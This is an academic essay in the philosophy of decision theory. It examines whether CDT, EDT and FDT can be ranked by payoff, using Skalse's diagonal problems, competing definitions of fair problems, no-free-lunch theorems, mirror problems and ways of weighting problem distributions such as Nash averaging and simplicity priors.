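Skalse adds that two common complaints about Newcomb's problem do not apply here. Causal decision theorists say that one-boxers are richer because they had better options, but here a follower of X and a follower of its rival face boxes with identical contents. Others doubt that anyone could predict people's choices so accurately, but the organizer only has to compute what X recommends, and X would be of little use to its followers if nobody could do that.

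The diagonal problem also reveals a gap in Yudkowsky's argument that, on decision-determined problems, nobody can outperform an agent who knows what each kind of choice pays and makes the one that pays best. This is true of any agent with that knowledge, but a follower of X cannot always have it. If X recommends the clear box, the opaque box contains $2,000. If X's followers knew this and X recommended acting on it, X would be recommending the opaque box, which would then be empty.

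Provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about provability, makes the difficulty precise. In this setting, a problem is fair if any two agents who act alike get the same outcome. For every theory expressible in this setting, some fair problem gives the second-best outcome to agents who act as the theory recommends and the best outcome to agents who do anything else. However, for any single problem that is provably fair, a version of UDT gets the best outcome if its axioms include the true facts about which act leads to which outcome. This strengthened version still has a diagonal problem, one built to defeat it, so the result does not produce one theory that is best on every fair problem.

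### Would a stricter definition exclude Newcomb's problem?

Suppose we call a problem unfair whenever the payoffs depend on what the agent's own theory recommends. This excludes the diagonal problem for X when the agent follows X, but it also excludes Newcomb's problem. A predictor who knows that the agent follows CDT can predict her choice by working out what CDT recommends, and then fill the box accordingly. The twin prisoner's dilemma and the blackmail problem would be excluded for the same reason, and FDT's defenders would lose most of the cases in which FDT is supposed to do well.

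A narrower rule would forbid any reference to a particular theory. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor models whoever is choosing, while in the diagonal problem, the organizer computes X no matter who is choosing. In programming terms, Newcomb's problem has a variable where the diagonal problem has a constant, and replacing one with the other changes which theories do well. If the organizer instead leaves the opaque box empty whenever *the agent's own* theory permits taking it, then agents whose theory recommends the clear box get $1,000, agents whose theory recommends the opaque box get nothing, and FDT agents do as well as anyone can. Conversely, replacing the prediction of the agent in Newcomb's problem with a simulation of a TDT agent gives drnickbone's problem.

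This rule separates fair problems from unfair ones as a defender of FDT would want, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider something like it in a footnote. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, may win. They suggest that it would be fairer to compare Fiona's result in this game with Carl's result in a game that punishes acting like Carl. But they do not know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists. They want a simple formal criterion of fairness and admit that they lack one.

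The rule is also easy to evade, because an organizer can consult a computer program, a handbook or a copy of some particular person without mentioning a decision theory. It may also exclude problems that agents actually face. A goalkeeper who dives where followers of the standard coaching manual would shoot puts those players at a disadvantage, though he knows nothing about the player in front of him. If opponents like this are common, a theory's performance against them seems relevant to how good the theory is to have.

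We could instead say that a fair problem must offer every agent the same payoff for the same choice. This condition isn't neutral between CDT and FDT, because they disagree about what an agent would have received if she had chosen differently. According to CDT, the diagonal problem passes because the contents of the boxes are the same for everyone and no choice affects them, but Newcomb's problem fails because one-boxers typically have better options than two-boxers. According to FDT, Newcomb's problem passes because each choice has the same average payoff whoever is choosing, but the diagonal problem for FDT fails because taking the opaque box would pay an FDT agent nothing and everyone else $2,000.

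The same definition therefore excludes different problems depending on who applies it. In these two cases, each theory's supporters can use it to exclude the problem on which their theory loses. Forbidding problems that refer to particular theories is still the best way to keep Newcomb's problem while excluding diagonal ones, but it looks more like a convention for choosing test cases than an account of what makes a problem unfair.

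### Do the two agents face the same problem?

Skalse considers another reply, that a follower of X and a follower of its rival face different decision problems. If the agents know which theories they follow, they will draw different conclusions from their own choices. A follower of X who finds herself taking the opaque box can infer that X permits this and that the box is therefore empty, but a follower of the rival cannot infer this from making the same choice. If they face different problems, X has not done worse than its rival on any one problem.

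Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* had made a similar objection. Agents who don't follow TDT know that they are not the agent in Omega's simulation. The TDT agent doesn't know this about herself, because she follows TDT and not because of anything she decides. One commenter agreed that this was unfair and added that Yudkowsky's definition of fairness misses it.

To assess this reply, we need to know when two agents face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which their situations can be equivalent:

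- They are physically equivalent if the same acts are available and have the same consequences, with the same utilities.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

In the diagonal problem for X, a follower of X and a follower of its rival are in situations that are physically and experientially equivalent, but not epistemically equivalent. The reply that they face different problems works only if two agents must be in epistemically equivalent situations to face the same problem.

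That requirement also affects Newcomb's problem. Suppose a CDT agent and an EDT agent each know which theory they follow and can predict what they will do. The CDT agent expects to take both boxes, so she is 99% sure that the opaque box is empty. The EDT agent expects to one-box, so she is 99% sure that it is full. Because they are in different epistemic states, they face different problems, and we can no longer use their winnings to compare the theories on a single problem. They could still face the same problem if neither could predict her own choice, but it would be odd if we could compare theories only when agents did not know themselves well.

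This difficulty is especially serious for a ranking by expected performance. To compare two theories by V(T), we have to evaluate both on the same problem p. If p includes everything the agent believes about her own choice, two self-aware agents who would choose differently can hardly ever face the same problem, so we can hardly ever compare their theories. It seems better to identify problems by their physical set-up and by what the agent observes, and to let her beliefs about herself vary with her theory. The diagonal problem for X then counts as one problem, and X loses on it.

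Another variant discussed under *Problematic Problems for TDT* makes the two agents' situations more alike by giving each the same chance that Omega simulated someone like her. Omega tosses a coin, simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the simulated agent one-boxes. Both agents can work out that the simulated CDT agent two-boxes and the simulated TDT agent one-boxes, so they agree that the opaque box is 50% likely to be full. They still disagree about what they could infer from their own choices. The TDT agent one-boxes and averages $500,000, while the CDT agent takes both boxes and averages $501,000. CDT therefore does better on a problem that treats the two theories symmetrically.

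### Choosing rightly and earning less

A defender of X can also admit that its followers earn less but deny that they chose wrongly. Rational choices often turn out badly, and buying a lottery ticket doesn't become rational because the ticket wins. But as Skalse notes, this excuse usually depends on the agent's ignorance, and a follower of X has information that logically implies what is in the opaque box.

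A better defense of X is that no other advice from it would have made its followers richer. X had only two definite recommendations to choose from. Its followers get $1,000 if it recommends the clear box, as it did, and nothing if it recommends the opaque box. TDT has a similar defense in the coin-toss version. TDT agents average $500,000 there, but they would average $1,000 if TDT recommended two-boxing, because both simulated agents would then two-box. CDT has no such defense. One commenter wrote that CDT makes a stupid mistake and "happens to pay it less dearly than TDT". Its followers average $501,000, but they would average $1,000,000 if CDT recommended one-boxing.

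This suggests judging a theory by whether its followers did as well as they could have under any advice the theory might have given. A commenter on the same post imagined giving every CDT agent a billion dollars for turning up to Newcomb's problem. TDT agents could not catch up, but they should still leave with $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. By this standard, TDT does well and CDT does badly, even though the CDT agents end up with more money.

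This standard is built into FDT, so a causal decision theorist will not accept it as a neutral test. Schwarz thinks rational agents can foreseeably do worse than irrational ones, and he sees no reason to conclude that defecting in the twin prisoner's dilemma is a mistake. Defenders of FDT usually reject this kind of excuse when CDT agents end up poor, so they need to explain why they can use a better version of it when FDT agents do badly. They can point out that different advice from CDT would have helped the twins, while different advice from FDT would not help its followers in FDT's diagonal problem. But defenders of CDT and FDT already disagree about whether that difference matters.

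Skalse also argues that if a follower of X is right to take the clear box, a follower of the rival theory is presumably not wrong to take the opaque one, since she knows it contains $2,000. What is rational in a given situation would then depend on which theory the agent follows. Skalse finds it unclear how to make sense of this, and suspects that the only way is to say that the two agents face different problems after all.

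None of this changes the payoffs. Even if X's followers make no mistake in choosing, they receive $1,000 while the rival's followers receive $2,000, and V(T) includes that difference.

### Dominance over a class of problems

If no theory is best on every problem, we can still look for one that is never beaten on some interesting class of problems, as Daniel Hintze did in *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*. A theory T dominates another theory U over a class if T does at least as well as U on every problem in the class and better on at least one. V(T) is then at least as high as V(U) however we weight those problems.

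Whether one theory dominates another depends heavily on which class of problems we consider. If the class includes only problems in which nothing about the agent matters except acts she has already performed, no theory outperforms CDT. Once we add Newcomb's problem, EDT and FDT each beat CDT in at least one problem. In the class containing just Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, FDT dominates both CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to extend this result to all fair problems, but the extension fails if the diagonal problem for FDT counts as fair. The table shows how much more or less than CDT each theory earns under theory-level scoring.

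| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 0 | +$979,000 | +$979,000 |
| Smoking lesion | 0 | −$1,000 | 0 |
| Diagonal problem for FDT | 0 | 0 | −$1,000 |

No theory in this table dominates any other, because each beats each of the others on some problem. Dominance is a partial order, which means it can leave pairs of theories unranked, as it does with every pair here.

The ranking depends on the weights *n*, *s* and *d* given to Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the diagonal problem. Compared with CDT, EDT gains 979,000*n* − 1,000*s* and FDT gains 979,000*n* − 1,000*d*. FDT therefore ranks above EDT whenever *s* is greater than *d*. It ranks below CDT only if the diagonal problem has more than 979 times the weight of Newcomb's problem.

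The ranking depends on the stakes as well as the weights. If the organizer puts $1,000,000 in the clear box and uses $2,000,000 for the opaque one, FDT loses $1,000,000 on the diagonal problem instead of $1,000. CDT then overtakes FDT once *d* rises to slightly below *n*, and FDT stays ahead of EDT only if *s* is more than a thousand times *d*.

In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone asks whether real predictors are more likely to present agents with Newcomb's problem and prisoner's dilemmas or with problems like his own. An agent who expected mostly the latter would apparently want to stop following TDT, which is awkward because TDT's followers are not supposed to need to change themselves. There is some reason to expect diagonal problems, which are built to defeat a given theory, to be rare, since an organizer must know the theory well enough to compute its advice and must also want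 to reward people for departing from it. But this is an empirical claim, and it could be false wherever a theory becomes popular enough to be worth exploiting. Someone who declares diagonal problems unfair gives them zero weight without investigating how common they are. Counting every possible problem equally is also a choice of weights.

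## Do no-free-lunch theorems force a choice of problem distribution?

If we count every possible problem equally, perhaps all decision theories tie. Computer scientists have proved similar results, called no-free-lunch theorems, for search and learning methods, and people sometimes cite them in debates about decision theory. If the theorems apply there too, we cannot rank decision theories by their payoffs until we decide which problems count for more.

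### The theorems, and a check by hand

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) compares methods for finding a high or low value of an unknown function. The function assigns one of finitely many values to each of finitely many inputs. A search method tries inputs one at a time, without repeats, and can use the values it has already seen to choose the next input. Wolpert and Macready prove that if we run any two methods on every possible function, both will produce each possible list of values equally often. Their average scores are therefore the same under any scoring rule that depends only on those lists. Even when the aim is to find a high value, a method that moves towards higher values does no better on average than one that moves towards lower values or one that picks inputs at random.

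The smallest interesting case has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two values, 0 and 1, so there are four possible functions. One method evaluates *a* first and the other evaluates *b* first.

| f(a) | f(b) | Values found, *a* first | Values found, *b* first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four lists appears once in each of the last two columns. If the aim is to find a 1 at the first look, each method succeeds on two of the four functions. The only other method is to toss a coin between these two, because only one input remains after the first look.

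In supervised learning, the learner sees a function's values at some inputs and has to guess the rest. Suppose *f* assigns 0 or 1 to each of *a* and *b*, with every such function equally likely, and the learner sees that *f*(*a*) = 1. Either guess about *f*(*b*) is then right half the time. Lattimore and Hutter's *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states the general result that if there are *k* possible values and every function is equally likely, every learning algorithm can expect to get a fraction (*k* − 1)/*k* of the unseen cases wrong. The forum post *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* explains why with a die. If someone chose each value by a separate roll, knowing some of the values wouldn't help us predict the others.

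### Equal on average, or beaten somewhere

A weaker result is often also called a no-free-lunch theorem. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a machine-checked version of a textbook theorem about learners that sort cases into two classes. According to the theorem, for each such learner there is some distribution of data on which it fails. This does not imply that all learners do equally well on average.

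Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, separates the two kinds of result. Claims that all methods perform equally well on average depend on how we weight the possible situations, while claims that every method fails somewhere do not. Belot quotes an argument of the second kind by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any machine that learns patterns, Putnam constructs a pattern it cannot learn. Someone can then build another machine that learns this pattern and everything the first could learn. So no machine is best, but some machines are better than others however we weight the situations.

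Skalse's diagonal construction likewise shows only that each decision theory loses on some problem. A theory that always recommends the option with the smallest payoff has a diagonal problem, and so does CDT, but this is no reason to think the two are equally good.

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves another result of this kind and compares it to the no-free-lunch theorems. An agent must choose one of *n* closed boxes. A predictor who knows how likely she thinks she is to choose each box puts a prize in the first box that she gives a probability of at most 1/*n*. Such a box exists because the probabilities add up to 1. By her own estimate, she then has at least a 1 − 1/*n* chance of choosing wrongly, which is 90% with ten boxes. Hoang concludes that no decision algorithm can guarantee the best choice in every problem, and that we can at most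 design one to choose well "often". How often an algorithm chooses well depends on which problems it meets.

### Why the theorems do not carry over directly

A decision theory takes the payoffs as input, whereas a search method is not given the function it searches. Suppose one box contains $1 and another contains $100, and in a second problem the amounts are swapped. Someone who cannot tell which box is which averages $50.50 over the two problems, whichever box she opens. Someone who knows the amounts takes $100 both times, as CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend. A theory that recommends the smallest payoff earns $1 both times. So the theories do not tie even when every arrangement of the payoffs is included.

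Turning every reward into a punishment doesn't help either. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) pair each environment with a dual in which every reward has the opposite sign, and give the two equal weight. An agent who ignores rewards averages zero, because she loses in the dual whatever she gains in the original environment. Agents who respond to rewards need not average zero. If pressing a button wins $1 in one environment and loses $1 in the other, an agent who can tell them apart will press it only in the first. Alexander and Hutter prove that each such agent has a counterpart who treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards, and who gets exactly the opposite score.

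To make decision theories tie, we need problems in which knowing the payoffs doesn't help.

### Mirror problems

The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains the tie between learners by noting that each distribution on which a learner does well has an "inverse" on which it does badly. We can do something similar for decision theories by pairing a problem that penalizes a disposition with a mirror problem that rewards it by the same amount.

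In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000, a difference of $979,000. For the mirror problem, suppose a flawless predictor pays $979,000 to anyone she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing to anyone else.

| Disposition | Newcomb's problem | Mirror problem | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $990,000 | $0 | $495,000 |
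| Two-boxing | $11,000 | $979,000 | $495,000 |

Agents in the mirror problem know exactly what it pays but have nothing to choose. Their payoff depends on what they would do in a different problem. An agent could adopt a disposition to two-box to collect the $979,000, but she would then lose the same amount on average in Newcomb's problem.

The same method works for a whole class of problems. Suppose each problem *p* has a mirror *p*\* with the same weight, and that for every theory T

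payoff(T, *p*\*) = *c* − payoff(T, *p*)

where *c* may differ between pairs but is the same for every theory. Each pair then adds *c* times the weight of *p* to every theory's total, so V(T) is the same for all of them. In the example, *c* is $990,000. For the choice between $1 and $100, it is $101. The mirror pays $100 to people who would take the $1 and $1 to people who would take the $100, so everyone averages $50.50. The theory that recommends the smallest payoff now ties with all the others.

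Whether mirror problems are fair depends on the definition of fairness. The predictor responds only to what an agent would choose, whatever theory or algorithm she uses, so these problems meet both the usual requirement that payoffs depend on choices or dispositions and Greene's requirement. Yudkowsky and Soares rule them out, because their stricter definition excludes rewards for behavior in other problems. They discuss a similar case in which an agent may take $1 or $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she needs a $1,000 medical check-up. An EDT agent who expects to take the $1 regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. CDT and FDT agents take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a game that punishes everyone who takes the $100 in this problem, and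 say that CDT's poor results in that game are no evidence against CDT.

The stricter definition makes a difference. Suppose we move the mirror's reward into Newcomb's problem. The boxes work as before, but a flawless predictor also mails a check for $1,958,000 to anyone she expects to take both boxes in this problem. One-boxers still average $990,000, but two-boxers now average $1,969,000, so they lead by $979,000, the same amount they trailed by before. Yudkowsky and Soares would count this problem as fair. If we weight it equally with the ordinary version, agents who one-box in both average $990,000, as do agents who two-box in both, such as CDT agents. EDT and FDT agents one-box in the ordinary version and two-box in the new one, so they average $1,479,500. Agents who make the same choice in both problems tie, as blind search methods do, while agents who respond to the difference between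 the problems do better.

Decision theories therefore tie only if we include rewards for what an agent would do in some other problem. For example, an employer who hires only people she expects not to steal from the till rewards them for a choice they have not yet faced. There is reason to include such rewards, because a ranking by expected performance is supposed to count everything an agent gets because of her theory, and this could include the job.

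### The argument for relativity

We can now state the argument that payoff comparisons between decision theories are always relative to a problem distribution:

1. No decision theory does at least as well as every other on every problem.
2. Nobody can exclude a problem from the comparison without begging the question.
3. We should compare decision theories by their payoffs.
4. Therefore, any comparison of decision theories is relative to the weights we put on problems.

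The first premise is true, but it allows one theory to do at least as well as another on every problem, as Putnam's improved machine does. The weights would then be irrelevant to comparing those two. The argument needs the stronger claim that whenever two theories really differ, each earns more than the other on some problem. This claim is also true if we may include any problem we like, since a predictor who fills envelopes only for agents who would act as a given theory recommends can favor either theory. But such a problem rewards dispositions, so the first premise is strong enough only when combined with the second.

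Some people hope to escape the first premise with a selector, a theory that identifies the problem and switches accordingly, like the one proposed in the dispute over Agent Simulates Predictor. A selector could follow EDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the smoking lesion. It would earn as much as the better of the two on each problem, so it would rank at least as high as either however the problems are weighted. Apparent trade-offs between theories are therefore sometimes avoidable.

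But a selector is itself a decision theory, so Skalse's construction gives a diagonal problem for it, however often we amend the selector. The selector also fails on mirror problems. It may correctly identify the predictor who pays two-boxers, but its choice of theory at that point can't affect the payment, which depends on what it would do in Newcomb's problem.

Machine learning researchers often choose among algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data withheld from it and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares a scientist who does this with one who keeps the algorithm with the *most* errors. Each procedure is itself a learning algorithm, so the two do equally well on average over all possible functions. Almost everyone would still choose the first procedure, and Wolpert says this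 preference must reflect an assumption about which functions are likely, although nobody has managed to state it formally. A selector that learns from experience which decision theory suits which problem needs a similar assumption.

The second premise is too strong, because only some exclusions beg the question. Someone who rejects the mirror problem because it rewards irrational people is assuming that two-boxing is irrational. Causal decision theorists make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, as *Problematic Problems for TDT* points out. Other exclusions have independent grounds. For example, Demski's requirement in *Coherent Care* that agents' beliefs be accurate doesn't mention any favored theory. The mirror problem meets this requirement, since everyone may have true beliefs about what the predictor pays and why. We might also leave out a problem because nobody ever faces it,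 which is an empirical claim that anyone can check.

The argument does not need such a strong premise. Anyone who gives a problem zero weight needs a reason, just as they would for giving it a weight of 5%. If the reason is good, the resulting comparison may be good too, but it still depends on the choice of weight.

Many causal decision theorists would reject the third premise, since they think a rational agent can foreseeably end up poorer than an irrational one. Payoff is also not the only way to assess a method. Hoang notes that the case for Bayesian reasoning is based on its many attractive properties, not on a proof that it always performs best. For example, it protects people from accepting a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Hoang suggests that decision theorists might look for desirable properties that only one family of theories can have. A ranking based on such properties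 would not need a problem distribution, although people could still disagree about which properties matter.

Even if we accept all three premises, the conclusion does not quite follow, because we can compare payoffs without averaging them. Wolpert and Macready point out that two search methods with equal averages may still differ in how far each can fall behind the other. Suppose one theory earns $100 more than another on a single problem and $1 less on each of a hundred others. Their equally weighted averages are the same, but the first theory never trails by more than $1, while the second trails by $100 on one problem. Someone who cares about the worst shortfall can rank the first theory higher without weighting the problems, though she must still decide which problems to consider.

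### What follows

Any ranking of decision theories by payoff depends on assumptions about the problems. Ranking by average payoff requires weights on the problems, while ranking by worst case or dominance requires choosing a class of problems. This applies to Yudkowsky and Soares as much as to their critics, because their hope that FDT is never beaten on fair problems depends on a definition of "fair" that excludes mirror problems.

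The no-free-lunch theorems do not imply that all weightings are equally reasonable, or that we should weight all problems equally. Wolpert says explicitly that they do not recommend a uniform distribution, which he treats as a mathematical tool. He emphasizes that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. Lattimore and Hutter show how strange the uniform assumption is. If the sky has been blue every day for a thousand years, someone who gives equal weight to every possible sequence of colors must think it just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Lattimore and Hutter would give simpler patterns more weight. The search theorem also fails for most structured classes of functions. When the functions in a class are weighted equally, all search methods have the same average performance only if the class contains every rearrangement of each function's values.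 Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that classes relevant in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

To settle the ranking, we need to know something about how the world departs from uniformity, not just that it does. Wolpert and Macready show that search methods tie again if we average over all possible *distributions* of functions, so knowing only that the world has some structure favors no method. Similarly, a defender of one-boxing needs a reason to think that Newcomb's problem is more important than its mirror, not just that the two are unlikely to be exactly equally common.

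A commenter on *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* argues that if every policy does equally well under the uniform distribution, we can ignore the possibility that this distribution is correct when choosing between policies. Suppose someone is 90% confident that Newcomb's problem and its mirror have equal weight, and 10% confident that only Newcomb's problem ever occurs. The first possibility favors neither disposition, so one-boxing's expected lead comes entirely from the second and is 10% × $979,000 = $97,900. Someone who put the remaining 10% on a world with only the mirror problem would get the opposite answer, so the two would need evidence about which world is more likely.

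To compare one-boxing with two-boxing on these two problems, they would only need to know which problem has the greater product of weight and stakes, not a complete list of problems with exact weights. For example, if the mirror problem paid two-boxers only $97,900, one-boxing would have the higher expected payoff as long as Newcomb's problem had more than 1/11 of the total weight.

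## Choosing a distribution before looking at the world

Instead of observing which problems agents face, we could perhaps use a general principle to set the weights in advance without favoring any theory. We might weight every problem equally, give simpler problems more weight, or use the agent's starting probabilities.

### Equal weights

The result of equal weighting depends on how we divide situations into problems, so equal weighting isn't neutral. If Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the diagonal problem for FDT each get a third of the weight, EDT and FDT tie. Each gains $979,000 over CDT on Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000 on one of the others, so both average $326,000 more than CDT.

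Suppose someone lists the smoking lesion as ten problems, one for each of ten diseases that a lesion might cause. EDT loses $1,000 on ten of the twelve problems, so its average lead over CDT is (979,000 − 10,000)/12 = $80,750. FDT's average lead is (979,000 − 1,000)/12 = $81,500, so FDT now ranks first. If the list had instead contained ten versions of the diagonal problem, EDT would have ranked first by the same margin.

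Machine learning researchers have the same difficulty when they rank AI systems by average score on a collection of tasks. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with three agents and three tasks, to which it adds a minor variant of the third task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Variant of task 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
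| Agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
| Agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

The variant tests almost nothing new, but it reverses the ranking.

Their solution, Nash averaging, uses a game to set the weights. One player chooses a mix of agents to make the average score high, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to make it low. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix, and the second player's mix gives the weights on the tasks. If several mixes qualify, the method uses the most even one. A copy of a task gives the second player no new way to lower the scores, so the copies share the original's weight.

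We can try this on decision theories. Balduzzi and colleagues rescaled each task's scores to run from 0 to 1, and doing the same here gives a simple table.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Diagonal problem for FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EDT | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| FDT | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second player puts 1/3 on each problem, because if she favored one of them, the first player would avoid the theory that fails there. Every theory then averages 2/3. If the list contains ten copies of the smoking lesion, for twelve problems in total, each copy gets 1/30 and the theories still tie. Equal weights on all twelve would give CDT and FDT an average of 11/12 and EDT only 2/12.

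Nash averaging therefore makes the ranking independent of how many times we list a problem, but it has other drawbacks. Rescaling treats a $979,000 difference as no more important than a $1,000 one, so a $326,000 lead over CDT became a tie. The weights also depend on which theories we compare. If we leave out EDT and keep the other scores, no remaining theory fails the smoking lesion, and that problem's weight drops from 1/3 to zero.

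The method is also adversarial. Without the diagonal problem, FDT scores 1 and the other two theories average 1/2. Adding the diagonal problem brings FDT down to a tie, no matter how rare such problems are. Every theory has a diagonal problem, so any leading theory could lose its lead this way. Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash "a harsh master" and acknowledge that users may have good reason to disagree with its weights.

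In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) also find it unsatisfying to judge agents by the hardest tasks. They use a three-player game. Two players each pick an agent and try to outscore the other, while the third picks a task and gains more the further apart the two scores are. An agent's rating is the average amount a player would gain by switching to that agent from the most stable equilibrium, and this amount is never more than zero. Copies don't affect the ratings, and an agent that does at least as well as another on every task never gets a lower rating. When Marris and colleagues rated language models on 18 tasks, four models tied for first. The three decision theories would also tie on the rescaled scores, because their positions in the table are symmetric.

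Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, object that ignoring copies leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. This is a serious objection for a ranking by expected performance. Ten entries for the smoking lesion might be an accident of how someone wrote the list, or they might record that agents face such choices ten times as often as Newcomb's problem. We should correct for the copies only in the first case, but the list alone doesn't show which case applies.

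A less drastic approach is to make similar problems share some of their weight. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), Berriaud and Wattenhofer represent each task as a point in space and draw a ball of fixed radius around it. Every location inside a ball carries the same weight, which is split equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. If two tasks are identical and a third is far away, the identical ones get 1/4 of the total weight each and the third gets 1/2. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) tested a related method on 148 AI benchmarks, using their written descriptions to measure similarity. When they listed some benchmarks several times, models moved by an average of 0.63 places in the ranking under this method, compared with 1.95 under equal weights.

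These methods need a measure of similarity, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the user. For decision problems, the rival theories suggest different measures. A causal decision theorist may see Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion as near-duplicates, since in both the agent can take an extra $1,000 without affecting anything else she cares about. An evidential decision theorist may agree, because each act has the same average payoff in both problems. A defender of FDT will say the two are very different, because only Newcomb's problem contains a model of the agent's decision. Going back to equal weights does not avoid the issue because, as Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out, equal weights also carry assumptions, such as that all the tasks are equally dissimilar.

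### Simplicity weights

There are infinitely many possible problems, so we cannot give them all the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, faced this difficulty when they tried to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards, with total rewards of at most 1. They score an agent π by

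Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × reward(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ of this kind that follows computable rules, and reward(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The formula has the same form as V(T), with agents in place of theories.

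Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but nobody would choose it. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that their measure rewards agents, on average, for this kind of judgement.

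In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. The weights could instead be read as expressing only what we mean by general ability, not as probabilities. That may be good enough for a definition of intelligence, but a ranking by expected performance is supposed to reflect the problems agents are likely to meet.

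The weights are also heavily concentrated on simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits (about as much information as a dozen typed characters), even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

Legg and Hutter's environments also leave out the problems that divide decision theories, such as the standard version of Newcomb's problem, in which the prediction varies with the agent. Each environment responds only to the history of its interaction with the agent, so it can reward her for what she has done but not for her dispositions. It could contain a program that happens to match hers and fill a box according to what that program does. But the program would stay the same if someone else took her place, as in drnickbone's problem, where Omega simulates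 a TDT agent no matter who is choosing. Once such an environment has filled the boxes, anyone can get an extra $1,000 by taking both.

We could repair this by using decision problems in Demski's sense, which take the agent's decision procedure as an input, and weighting them by the length of their descriptions. The ranking would then depend on very small differences in length. CDT overtakes EDT once the smoking lesion has more than 979 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. Ten extra bits divide a problem's weight by 1,024, so this happens if the shortest description of Newcomb's problem is ten bits longer than that of the smoking lesion, or little more than one typed character. For Newcomb's problem and its mirror, where the stakes are equal, a difference of one bit is enough to decide the ranking.

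Differences of this size depend on the language we write the descriptions in. Legg and Hutter measure length relative to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Switching to another such machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, the length of a program that translates between the two. The extra bits often don't matter when the descriptions are long, but ten of them divide a weight by 1,024. Someone who wanted CDT to win could choose a language with a one-word command for the smoking lesion and none for Newcomb's problem. Leike and Hutter conclude in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective". We might try to exclude contrived languages by requiring that a standard machine can translate them with a short program, but we would then have to choose the standard machine,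 as Leike notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Even with an agreed language, nobody could calculate the weights exactly, because no program can compute K(μ) in general. We also can't avoid the weights by looking for dominance, because Leike and Hutter show that no way of acting dominates any other over the class of all computable environments.

### The agent's own prior

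AIXI, an idealized agent that uses the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its prior, gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure because the measure weights environments the same way. We could instead weight environments by each agent's own prior, rather than asking which prior matches the correct weights.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory does roughly this. As Greene sets it out, the agent considers comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem. She values a strategy S by its cohesive expected utility:

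CoEU(S) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : S) × u(wᵢ)

Here u(wᵢ) is the utility of the possible world wᵢ, and ic stands for her initial credences, the probabilities she assigns before she has any evidence. A world includes all the problems she meets in it, so her initial credences also determine how much each problem counts. She then follows the best strategy in whatever problem she faces, even if a different act looks better given what she now knows. If she is unsure what her initial credences were, she averages over the possibilities.

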